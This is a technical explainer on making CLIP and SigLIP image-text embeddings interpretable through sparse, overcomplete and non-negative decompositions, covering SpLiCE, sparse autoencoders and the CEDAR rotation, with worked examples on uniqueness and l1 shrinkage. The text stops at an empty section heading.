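# Sparse, overcomplete and non-negative decompositions of vision-language model embeddings

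## CLIP embeddings and the idea of breaking them into concepts

A CLIP-type vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. A computer can use these embeddings to search photographs by description, sort images into categories it wasn't trained on, and pass pictures to a chatbot. But a typical embedding has 512 or 768 numbers, and a reader can't learn anything about the picture from any one of them. Sparse, overcomplete and non-negative decomposition is a family of methods that make an embedding readable by rewriting it as a short sum of concepts, such as "mare" or "beach sand", each with a positive weight.

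### How CLIP learns

The type takes its name from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe a training set of 400 million images, each paired with text that accompanied it on the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. They built this list starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

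The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the text encoder is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. A single matrix multiplication carries each encoder's output into a space that images and texts share, and the model then rescales the result to length one. The measure of likeness in that space is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

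Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, N × N values in all. N of these belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. Training pushes the real ones up and the mismatches down. For image i the loss is

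$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where s_ij is the cosine similarity of image i and text j, and τ, the temperature, is a number that training adjusts along with everything else. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images. OpenAI used N = 32,768, so every image poses a multiple-choice question with 32,768 captions as possible answers.

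The CLIP team first tried to train a model to predict captions word by word. A 63-million-parameter transformer trained this way learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Training the baseline to match images with captions instead made it learn four times faster still. This matters for interpreting the embedding in words, because the matching loss rewards only information that helps tell one caption from another. Training therefore does little to encourage the embedding to include details that captions never mention, but it does not exclude them either.

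### What people do with an embedding

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching directly. To sort photographs into cats, dogs and horses, one passes each class name through the text encoder, usually inside the sentence "A photo of a {label}.", and gives each photograph the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with its own. Radford and colleagues classified 76.2% of images correctly this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. This is the same accuracy as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the text. The template sentence added 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and averaging over 80 different templates added another 3.5. Bare names do worse partly because some are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has "crane" classes for both the bird and the construction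 machine.

A linear probe, by contrast, needs labelled examples. It is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder, with one vector of coefficients per class. Probes are a standard way to measure what information can easily be read from an embedding. With full training sets, they beat zero-shot classification by 10 to 25 points on most of the datasets OpenAI tried. On average, zero-shot classification did about as well as a probe trained on four examples per class.

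Zero-shot classification is mathematically a linear classifier too, with the text embeddings as its coefficients. Both uses therefore depend on how far an embedding points in some direction, not on the value of any single coordinate by itself.

### The encoders of 2026

Newer encoders have overtaken CLIP, although much interpretability work still uses it or its open reproduction, OpenCLIP. Its main successor is Google DeepMind's SigLIP line, which is trained to judge whether each image-text pair in the batch matches, rather than to pick the match from among the batch's options. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) added captioning and self-supervised objectives, trained on a collection of 10 billion images, and released models in four sizes, from 86 million to 1 billion parameters. With both using a ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels, SigLIP 2 reaches 78.2% zero-shot accuracy on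 ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for CLIP. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%.

Most people encounter these encoders as part of multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. The encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model, as Yang, Tang and colleagues point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They trained 210 such systems, from 70 encoders and three language models, to test low-compute ways of predicting which encoder will work well. Google's Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 share a SigLIP encoder of about 417 million parameters, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B uses SigLIP 2, as SiliconANGLE reports in *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026). *Unified Pix Token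 And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) names Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL as open models that build on the SigLIP method.

Zhang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Penguin-VL*, call CLIP or SigLIP pretraining the prevailing practice for vision encoders, but argue that the contrastive objective is poorly suited to the task. Their own encoder starts from a language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) describes other designs, such as Chameleon and Emu3, that put discrete image codes into the same stream as the text.

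A multimodal language model usually receives many vectors per image (256 in Gemma 3), each for a patch of the picture, whereas search and zero-shot classification use a single vector for the whole image. Most work on decomposition has focused on the single vector.

### Why the coordinates are unreadable

An embedding can't be interpreted one coordinate at a time, because a single coordinate responds to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined which images activate individual coordinates of a large CLIP model and found mixtures such as cellphones and rulers. The paper scores each coordinate by how similar its activating images are, as measured by a separate vision model, DINOv2. A unit that responds only to close-up pictures of koalas scores 0.9. In each of the five places the paper examined, including the final embedding,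 the best original coordinate scored 0.01. The score matches human judgment reasonably well. When shown two sets of images, people picked the higher-scoring set as the more focused one 79% of the time.

I would not lean on the exact size of that gap.

A raw coordinate takes some value for every image, and the score rescales those values to run from 0 to 1. Images with middling values therefore still count, and they pull the average towards the similarity of two random images. A unit that is inactive for most images largely avoids this effect. The mixtures among the top images are better evidence than the score.

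The reverse problem is that one concept spreads over many coordinates, which we should expect given CLIP's training loss. Rotating the whole shared space, images and texts together, by some rotation R doesn't change any cosine similarity, since (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v. The training loss and every zero-shot prediction therefore stay the same too. But each coordinate becomes a blend of the old ones, so a concept that was on coordinate 37 alone could be spread across all 512. CLIP's last step before rescaling is a matrix multiplication, which can absorb R, so the model can produce either set of axes, and the loss is the same for both.

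### Concepts as directions

Even if the axes of the embedding space have no meaning, other directions might. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each high-level concept corresponds to a direction in the space. A scene's embedding is then roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts in it, each weighted by the concept's prominence. Researchers developed the idea on word vectors and language models. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version that covers both text and images, in which the text "horse" and the horse in a photograph contribute along related directions.

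Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) tested this additivity in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. They pasted one picture into the top left quarter of a blank image and another into the bottom right, embedded the collage, and found the weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings that came closest to it. For ImageNet photographs the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the plain average that additivity would predict. But the fit was rough. The weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the collage embedding, which leaves around two fifths of the squared length unexplained (1 − 0.76² ≈ 0.42). The fit was closer for pairs of captions joined end to end, at 0.88. The test also used whole pictures, so extending its result to concepts within one photograph, such as "horse" and "beach", requires a further assumption.

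A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, far fewer than the number of things people photograph and write about. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. There are vastly more of these, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in magnitude (1/√512). However, the concepts then interfere with each other, since a dot product that measures one concept also picks up a little of every other concept present. With ten others of equal strength and random direction, the error is around 14% of the signal, and with 500 it is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if each image contains few of the concepts that the space can represent.

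### The form that the methods share

Put together, the two hypotheses suggest looking for a long list of directions and, for each image, a short selection from it. All the methods write this in the same way:

$$z \approx Cw = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_Kc_K$$

The embedding z has d numbers. The dictionary C is a matrix whose K columns, called atoms, are the fixed vectors from which the method rebuilds every embedding. Each atom's concept is its human-readable meaning. The reconstruction Cw is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by a number called its weight. It is a dense vector of d numbers that one can compare with z or use in its place.

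A decomposition is sparse if few of its weights are nonzero. The l0 count is the number of nonzero weights, and the l1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the embedding has dimensions (K > d). A decomposition is non-negative if no weight is below zero, which means concepts can be added but not subtracted.

SpLiCE, the method that Bhalla and colleagues propose, uses 15,000 atoms for embeddings of 512 numbers. One of their examples is a photograph with the caption "A foal on the beach laying next to a horse." Its seven largest weights are 0.10 for "wild horses", 0.08 for "blackandwhite bw", 0.07 for "mare", 0.03 for "beach sand", 0.02 for "horse", and 0.01 each for "resting" and "kissing".

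Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because SpLiCE rescales the reconstruction to length one at the end. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. Three of the atoms describe the animals, but "foal", the first noun in the caption, is not among the top seven. The phrase "blackandwhite bw" looks like a photographer's tag, and Bhalla and colleagues take it as a sign that CLIP encodes lighting and colour as well as objects. "Kissing" has a weight of only 0.01, so it might reflect how the two animals lie together or it might be noise.

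The atoms in this example come from words. After some filtering, Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. They passed these through CLIP's text encoder and corrected for the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions. Every atom has a name from the start, but the dictionary is limited to the words and phrases on the list. Many ImageNet classes are animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, that are hard to describe in one or two common words, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy on ImageNet significantly.

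The alternative is to learn the atoms from data. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* starts from a large table of image and text embeddings and searches jointly for the dictionary and sparse weights that reconstruct it with the smallest squared error. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with a wide middle layer in which few units are active at a time. The dictionary isn't limited to a word list, but its atoms have no names. A person or a language model has to examine the inputs that activate each atom and choose a label, and Peirone and colleagues warn that these labels can be oversimplified or too broad.

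## Why use more concept vectors than dimensions

Any 512 linearly independent atoms can rebuild every 512-dimensional embedding exactly if weights may be negative, but SpLiCE uses 15,000. With the extra atoms, an embedding can be written as a sum of fewer atoms, and more concepts can have their own. The drawback is that the same embedding can then be written in many ways.

### What the extra atoms add

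People have far more names for what they see in photographs than the embedding's 512 dimensions. If a dictionary has no atom for something, the decomposition has to combine atoms for other things, so the sum has more terms and the words fit less well.

Signal processing researchers adopted overcomplete dictionaries for much the same reason. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain that sine waves give short descriptions of music with strong harmonics, while wavelets (brief, localised ripples) suit images with sharp edges. A signal that contains both kinds of content has a long description in either set alone. Joining the two sets gives 2n atoms for n dimensions, so each part of the signal can be described with the atoms that suit it.

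Adding atoms also increases the number of possible short descriptions. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten atoms out of 512, and about 1.6 × 10³⁵ ways to choose ten out of 15,000. With more combinations available, it is more likely that at least one comes close to a given embedding.

Non-negative weights also require extra atoms because opposites such as day and night each need their own. With signed weights, one atom could represent both, with a positive weight for day and a negative weight for night. Because SpLiCE's weights are non-negative, Bhalla and colleagues include antonyms in its dictionary.

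A non-negative method must be overcomplete to cover the whole embedding space. In 512 dimensions, non-negative combinations of 512 perpendicular atoms produce only vectors with no negative coordinate along any atom, which make up one part in 2⁵¹² of the space. Covering every direction takes at least 513 atoms, or 1,024 if they must lie along perpendicular axes, with two opposite atoms on each axis.

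### One embedding, many decompositions

Take a space of two dimensions and three atoms of length one: "dog" at (1, 0), "beach" at (0, 1) and "dog on beach" at (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the embedding to explain is also (0.6, 0.8). For any number t, these weights rebuild it exactly:

$$w=(0.6-0.6t,\;\; 0.8-0.8t,\;\; t)$$

The third atom adds back exactly what the other two lose, so the first coordinate is 0.6 − 0.6t + 0.6t = 0.6 and the second is 0.8 − 0.8t + 0.8t = 0.8.

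| t | dog | beach | dog on beach | l0 count | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the rows. Requiring non-negative weights rules out t above 1, where the first two weights are negative, and t below 0, where the third is negative, but it still allows every value from 0 to 1.

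Minimising the l1 norm of the weights gives t = 1. The norm is 1.4|1 − t| + |t|, which equals 1.4 − 0.4t between 0 and 1, so it falls steadily to 1 at t = 1 and is larger everywhere else. Minimising the l0 count gives the same solution in this example. Minimising the sum of squared weights, the usual textbook way to choose among many solutions, gives t = 0.5 instead, which uses all three atoms.

The choice matters to anyone who interprets the weights. At t = 1, "dog" has zero weight even though the picture contains a dog, so counting dog photographs by that weight would miss this one. Something similar may have happened with the foal on the beach, where "horse" got much less weight than "wild horses" or "mare".

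With a real dictionary, the exact solutions have many more free parameters than the single t. If 15,000 atoms span 512 dimensions, there are 14,488.

### When the shortest sum is unique

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, gave a condition under which the ambiguity goes away. Let m be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between any two different atoms. This number is the dictionary's mutual coherence. An exact decomposition is the only sparsest one if its l0 count is below

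$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Bruckstein and colleagues set out the proof, which uses a quantity called the spark. This is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight nonzero, gives the zero vector. If two different sets of weights rebuild the same embedding, subtracting one set from the other gives weights that produce the zero vector. The number of nonzero weights in this difference must be at least the spark, so the two sets must have at least that many nonzero weights between them. If one set has fewer nonzero weights than half the spark, the other must have more than half, so it is less sparse.

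Finding the spark of a large dictionary is at least as hard as finding the sparsest solution, but m gives a lower bound on the spark. The cosines between any p atoms form a square matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 and whose other entries are at most m in absolute value. If (p − 1)m is less than 1, each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix is invertible and the p atoms are linearly independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/m, and half of that is the bound.

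In the dog and beach example, m is 0.8, the cosine between "beach" and "dog on beach". The bound is 1.125, so the theorem covers decompositions with one atom but not two. A decomposition with two atoms may not be unique, even if its weights are non-negative. For example, the embedding (0.5, 0.5) is both 0.5 of "dog" plus 0.5 of "beach" and 0.125 of "dog" plus 0.625 of "dog on beach".

The guarantee is very weak for SpLiCE. Bhalla and colleagues pruned the vocabulary so that no two concepts have a cosine similarity above 0.9. With m = 0.9, the bound is 1.06, so it covers only one concept, whereas SpLiCE's decompositions typically have 5 to 20. Covering even two would require every pair of concepts in the vocabulary to have a cosine similarity below one third, which is impossible for a list that includes "horse", "mare" and "wild horses".

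0.9 may not be the right figure, because SpLiCE subtracts the average concept embedding from every atom before it solves for the weights. Bhalla and colleagues describe the pruning before the centring, which suggests that the limit applies to the uncentred atoms, but they don't say so. In their test, centring lowered the average cosine from 0.72 to 0.14 for 71 pairs of antonyms, and from 0.87 to 0.61 for words paired with their own negations ("not" plus the word).

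As a rough estimate, if all atoms are about equally close to the average, centring turns a cosine c into (c − q)/(1 − q), where q is the squared length of the average vector. A value of q = 0.67 fits both of those drops well. A pair with cosine 0.9 would then end up at about 0.7, which would raise the bound to 1.2, so the theorem would still cover only one concept.

A better choice of atoms would help only up to a point. The Welch bound, a general limit on how far apart K vectors can be in d dimensions, gives

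$$m\ge\sqrt{\frac{K-d}{d(K-1)}}$$

With K = 15,000 and d = 512, m is at least 0.043, so the theorem would cover decompositions of at most 12 concepts, even with an ideal dictionary. With randomly chosen atoms, the closest of the 112 million pairs would have a cosine of roughly 0.25, and the theorem would cover at most two concepts.

These conditions are sufficient but pessimistic, because a single pair of near-synonyms sets m for the whole dictionary, even for a photograph that has nothing to do with either word. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a dictionary of random numbers has, for practical purposes, always the largest possible spark, which is 513 in 512 dimensions. In such a dictionary, any exact decomposition with up to 256 atoms is the sparsest. A long decomposition may therefore well be unique even though we can't prove it from coherence.

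The more serious problem is that real decompositions are approximate. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) notes that the search for sparse representations is generally unstable when there is noise, but proves that it is stable if the sum is short enough and the dictionary's atoms are dissimilar enough. A list of common words fails the second condition wherever it has near-synonyms. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, swapping one for the other loses only 19% of that component's squared length (1 − 0.9²). A small change in the photograph could therefore move the weight from "mare" to "horse", so it is safer to read the weights of near-synonyms as a group.

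### Dictionary size in word vectors

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues learned dictionaries for 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors, with 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 times as many dictionary vectors as dimensions. They then used the weights in place of the original vectors on six classification tasks and one task that compared word similarities with human ratings.

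Average performance rose with every increase up to ten times the dimensions, or 3,000 atoms, and declined after that. At ten times, the sparse vectors averaged 79.4 points, compared with 76.2 for the original GloVe vectors. The best multiple varied between sets of vectors, however. Faruqui and colleagues also tuned the size for three other sets of word vectors, choosing between ten and twenty times the dimensions, and the 48-dimensional set did best with twenty.

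This result may not carry over directly to SpLiCE. The experiment allowed negative weights, which SpLiCE does not. Although 91% of the GloVe weights were zero, each word still had about 270 nonzero weights out of 3,000, nearly as many as the 300 numbers in its original vector. A classifier with 3,000 inputs also has ten times as many coefficients to fit as one with 300, which might explain part of the gain.

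That experiment measured usefulness. Faruqui and colleagues tested readability separately by showing judges four words that score high on one dimension and an intruder that doesn't. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing. This test compared sparse vectors with dense ones, so it doesn't show whether dictionary size affects readability.

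There is a little evidence on how the size of a word dictionary affects decompositions of CLIP embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues compared vocabularies of 5,000 and 10,000 words on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The reconstructions were equally close to the original embeddings, but zero-shot classification was worse with 5,000 words. Even the smaller vocabulary has nearly ten times as many atoms as the embedding has dimensions, so the comparison doesn't test whether a dictionary needs to be overcomplete.

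### Width and readability in CLIP

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tests this more directly by training sparse autoencoders of six widths on CLIP's final 768-dimensional embedding. The narrowest had 768 units, the same as the number of embedding dimensions, and the widest had 64 times as many. Each unit has one atom, and about 20 units are active for a typical image at every width.

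To compare the widths, the paper uses the same score as for the original coordinates, which it calls the monosemanticity score. Write aₙ for a unit's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ for the cosine similarity of images n and m according to DINOv2. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m}$$

This is an average similarity in which a pair of images counts heavily only if both activate the unit strongly.

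The published formula fits the reported scores, but the one in an earlier version of the paper, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of aₙaₘ, can't have produced them. With 20 of 768 units active at a time, an average unit is active for 2.6% of images, and for both images in less than 0.1% of pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs would therefore keep its score below 0.001, yet both versions of the paper report the same best scores, many of them above 0.8.

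The paper checked the score against human judgment by putting 1,000 questions to 71 online workers on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed two grids, each containing the 16 photographs that most strongly activated one unit, and asked which grid's photographs looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time in the published version, up from 79% in the earlier one. Agreement was 56.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

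The headline results on width list the best unit in each autoencoder. That is a poor way to compare widths, because the maximum of 49,152 scores will tend to be higher than the maximum of 768 even if the units are no better on the whole. A unit that responds to just two near-identical photographs can score 1.00. The appendix of the earlier version has the averages as well. These are the figures for the Matryoshka variant, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the embedding on their own:

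| Units | Multiple of the dimensions | Best score | Mean score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 768 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 1,536 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 71.6% |
| 3,072 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| 6,144 | 8 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 76.0% |
| 12,288 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| 49,152 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

Most of the improvement comes before the dictionary is overcomplete. An autoencoder with as many units as the embedding has dimensions raises the mean score from 0.01 to 0.16, and about 90% of its units beat the original coordinates. Quadrupling the width adds another 0.07. The mean then declines, and at 64 times the embedding's width it is lower than at the original width. The score's bias against the original coordinates probably exaggerates the first increase, but it doesn't affect the comparison between widths.

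The pattern also holds when a smaller CLIP model replaces DINOv2 as the measure of similarity. The mean is then 0.48 for the original coordinates, 0.59 at the same width, 0.62 at four times that width and 0.54 at 64 times. The pattern isn't specific to the Matryoshka design either, since a plainer autoencoder peaked at between four and eight times the number of dimensions.

It is less clear how much a mean of 0.16 helps a reader. That mean is 0.15 higher than for the original coordinates, but when two units' scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2, people agreed with the score only about two thirds of the time. Scores also vary widely between units, with a standard deviation of 0.17 when there are as many units as embedding dimensions.

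Extra width does improve reconstruction and increase the number of clean units. With about 20 active units at every width, the unexplained share of the variance falls from 33.2% to 21.8%, as it should when there are more atoms to choose from. The fraction of units above any given score shrinks in the widest autoencoders, but the paper finds that the absolute number keeps growing. A wide dictionary might therefore suit a user who can discard the poor units, but perhaps not one who has to read whichever units activate.

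A wider dictionary could also contain many duplicates. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* checked for them in the autoencoder with 12,288 units by comparing the 16 images that activate each unit most. Of 75 million pairs of units, around 16,000 shared any images and only 20 shared more than half. This is reassuring, but the test could miss duplicates. ImageNet has over a thousand training photographs for most classes, so two units for the same kind of dog could easily have different top 16 images.

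### A rotation with no extra atoms

Because CLIP's training doesn't favour any particular axes, a good set of 768 might exist. Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, went looking for it. Their method, CEDAR, subtracts the mean embedding b, applies a rotation U, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, sets the others to zero and rotates back. Training searches for the rotation that makes the average error smallest:

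$$\min_U\;\mathbb{E}_z\left\|z-\left(U^{-1}\Pi_k(U(z-b))+b\right)\right\|_1$$

Πₖ keeps k coordinates, and the l1 norm adds up the errors rather than the weights. The rotation U = exp(A − Aᵀ) preserves lengths and angles for any matrix A, so training can adjust A freely. If U didn't have to preserve lengths and angles, training could concentrate the information just by rescaling coordinates. Training starts by keeping all 768 coordinates, where reconstruction is perfect, then gradually lowers k to 10 and finally draws it at random between 1 and 19.

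The result is a dictionary of 768 perpendicular atoms with signed weights. Each embedding can be written exactly as a weighted sum of these atoms in only one way, so the ambiguity between "dog", "beach" and "dog on beach" can't arise. Kubaty and colleagues name each axis after the word whose CLIP text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with it. They named axis 347 "lure", and the images that activate it most show anglers and freshly caught fish.

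Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 6,144 units, on ImageNet. They set a threshold for each method so that all left the same share of the variance unexplained, and counted the average number of active coordinates or units:

| Variance unexplained | CEDAR | BatchTopK | TopK | Matryoshka | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.5 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 27.3 |
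| 30% | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 13.7 |
| 35% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

At the loosest setting, the rotation is competitive with every method except BatchTopK. It falls behind as the reconstruction gets more accurate, needing 1.7 times as many concepts as BatchTopK at 35% error, 2.1 times at 30% and 2.7 times at 25%. The set-up, if anything, favours CEDAR, which trained with about 10 active coordinates. The TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained with 64 and 32 active units, which the threshold then reduced to a few.

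The absolute counts of active units look surprisingly low. About four explain 75% of the variance here, while a BatchTopK autoencoder of the same width in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* used 20 to explain 78%. The two experiments used versions of CLIP that take images at different resolutions, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. The ranking of the methods is therefore safer to rely on than the counts.

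Kubaty and colleagues also argue for CEDAR based on how much information its descriptions take. Picking one coordinate out of 768 takes less information than picking one unit out of 6,144, so they compare the logarithm of the number of possible selections. By that measure CEDAR comes second to BatchTopK at 30% and 35%, and third at 25%. The measure ignores the sign of each weight, which takes CEDAR one more bit per active coordinate. In the other tests, a linear probe did about as well on CEDAR's reconstructions as on most of the autoencoders' at matched error, but at 35% CEDAR tied for last at preserving each image's nearest neighbours.

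The user studies are more favourable to CEDAR. In the first, 23 people saw eight images, each with a list of five concepts from CEDAR and another five from a Matryoshka autoencoder, and on the whole they preferred CEDAR's lists. In the second, 22 people saw eight images, each with three concepts from each method mixed together, and ticked the relevant ones. They usually ticked two or three of CEDAR's and none or one of the autoencoder's. Both studies are small and compare CEDAR with only one competitor, which isn't the one that did best in the table. Both methods also have to name their directions, so a bad list might reflect bad names rather than bad directions.

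In a third study, 21 people rated captions that a text decoder wrote from sparse embeddings of ten images. Ratings for CEDAR's captions were close to those for captions from the full embeddings. Captions made by keeping only the largest of the original coordinates rarely described the image. This is good evidence that the rotation matters, but not evidence about overcompleteness, because the study didn't include an overcomplete dictionary.

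The results of Kubaty and colleagues support the claim that a short, readable description of an image doesn't require more atoms than dimensions. The autoencoder with 768 units likewise achieved most of the gain in readability at the original width. Kubaty and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that a suitable change of basis removes the need for overcomplete dictionaries, since larger dictionaries still need fewer concepts to approximate the embedding closely.

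Allowing negative weights also helps CEDAR use fewer vectors. Each axis has two directions, but the naming rule assigns a word only to the positive one, so it is unclear what a strongly negative weight on "lure" means. Rewriting CEDAR with non-negative weights would take two atoms per axis, giving an overcomplete dictionary of 1,536 atoms, twice the number of dimensions.

The choice of data probably helps too, because Kubaty and colleagues used ImageNet for both training and testing when they counted concepts, and its 1,000 classes are not many more than the 768 axes available to describe them. SpLiCE's word list covers the captions of a large part of the web, and nobody has shown that 768 perpendicular directions could cover them as well.

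## Why use only a few concepts for each image

An overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many exact decompositions of the same embedding, and preferring those with few concepts gives a method a way to choose among them. It also keeps the result short enough to read, since a person can take in ten words about a photograph but not 15,000.

### From the l0 count to the l1 norm and TopK

Bhalla and colleagues start from the problem of reconstructing an embedding to a chosen accuracy with as few concepts as possible. They want the non-negative weights with the lowest l0 count (the fewest nonzero weights) whose rescaled reconstruction has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with the embedding, for some small ε.

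This problem is hard to solve exactly. The l0 count changes only in whole-number steps, so it doesn't show which small changes to the weights would help, and an exact search may have to check combinations of atoms one by one. The problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

The usual substitute is the l1 norm, which for non-negative weights is just their sum. SpLiCE solves

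$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and λ sets the price of each unit of weight. This problem is convex: if no small change improves a solution, no large change does either. Computers can solve it quickly.

It is easiest to see what the penalty does when the atoms are perpendicular and have length one. Write a for an atom's match, meaning its dot product with the embedding. The squared error then splits into a separate term (w − a)² for each atom, plus a constant, so each weight only has to minimise

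$$(w-a)^2+2\lambda w$$

The slope of this expression is 2(w − a) + 2λ, which is zero at w = a − λ. If a is less than λ, the expression rises from the start and the best non-negative weight is zero. The solution is therefore

$$w=\max(a-\lambda,\,0)$$

A penalty on the squared weights would not produce these exact zeros. Its slope shrinks to zero as a weight approaches zero, so removing a tiny weight barely reduces the penalty.

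TopK, which many sparse autoencoders use, skips the penalty. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With perpendicular atoms and positive matches, this gives the best possible reconstruction from k atoms. Here are both methods applied to three matches:

| Match | l1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods select the same concepts but weight them differently. The first concept's match is 1.7 times as strong as the second's, and TopK preserves that ratio. The l1 penalty subtracts the same amount from both, so the first weight ends up three times the second. Rescaling the reconstruction to length one doesn't restore the ratio, because it multiplies both weights by the same number. One remedy is to refit the selected concepts' weights without the penalty.

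### What shrinkage does to the weights

In SpLiCE, the penalty probably exaggerates the ratios between weights a lot. Bhalla and colleagues set it at around 0.2 to 0.3 for most datasets. In their photograph of a foal on a beach, "wild horses" has a weight of 0.10 and "beach sand" 0.03. If the atoms were perpendicular and the penalty were 0.25, the photograph's matches with these concepts would be 0.35 and 0.28. The match with "wild horses" would be only 25% stronger, even though its weight is more than three times as large.

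Real atoms overlap, which distorts the weights further. Suppose a photograph matches "horse" at 0.5, "mare" at 0.4 and "beach" at 0.3. "Horse" and "mare" have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and "beach" is perpendicular to both. With λ = 0.2, "horse" gets a weight of 0.3 and "beach" gets 0.1. The weight on "horse" accounts for 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of the match with "mare", leaving 0.19. This is less than λ, so "mare" gets a weight of zero, even though it matches the photograph better than "beach" does.

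*Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* (Xia and Zhu, 2023) describes this as a general weakness of the l1 penalty, which tends to select one word from a highly correlated group more or less arbitrarily. As in the dog and beach example, a concept with zero weight may still be present in the image, and the ratio of two weights is a poor measure of the concepts' relative importance. The order of the weights is somewhat more reliable, at least for concepts that don't overlap.

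TopK can select redundant concepts when atoms overlap. If it simply picked the words in SpLiCE's vocabulary that best match a horse photograph, near-synonyms for "horse" could fill the whole list. Sparse autoencoders can avoid this because training shapes the values TopK selects from.

### Evidence from word vectors

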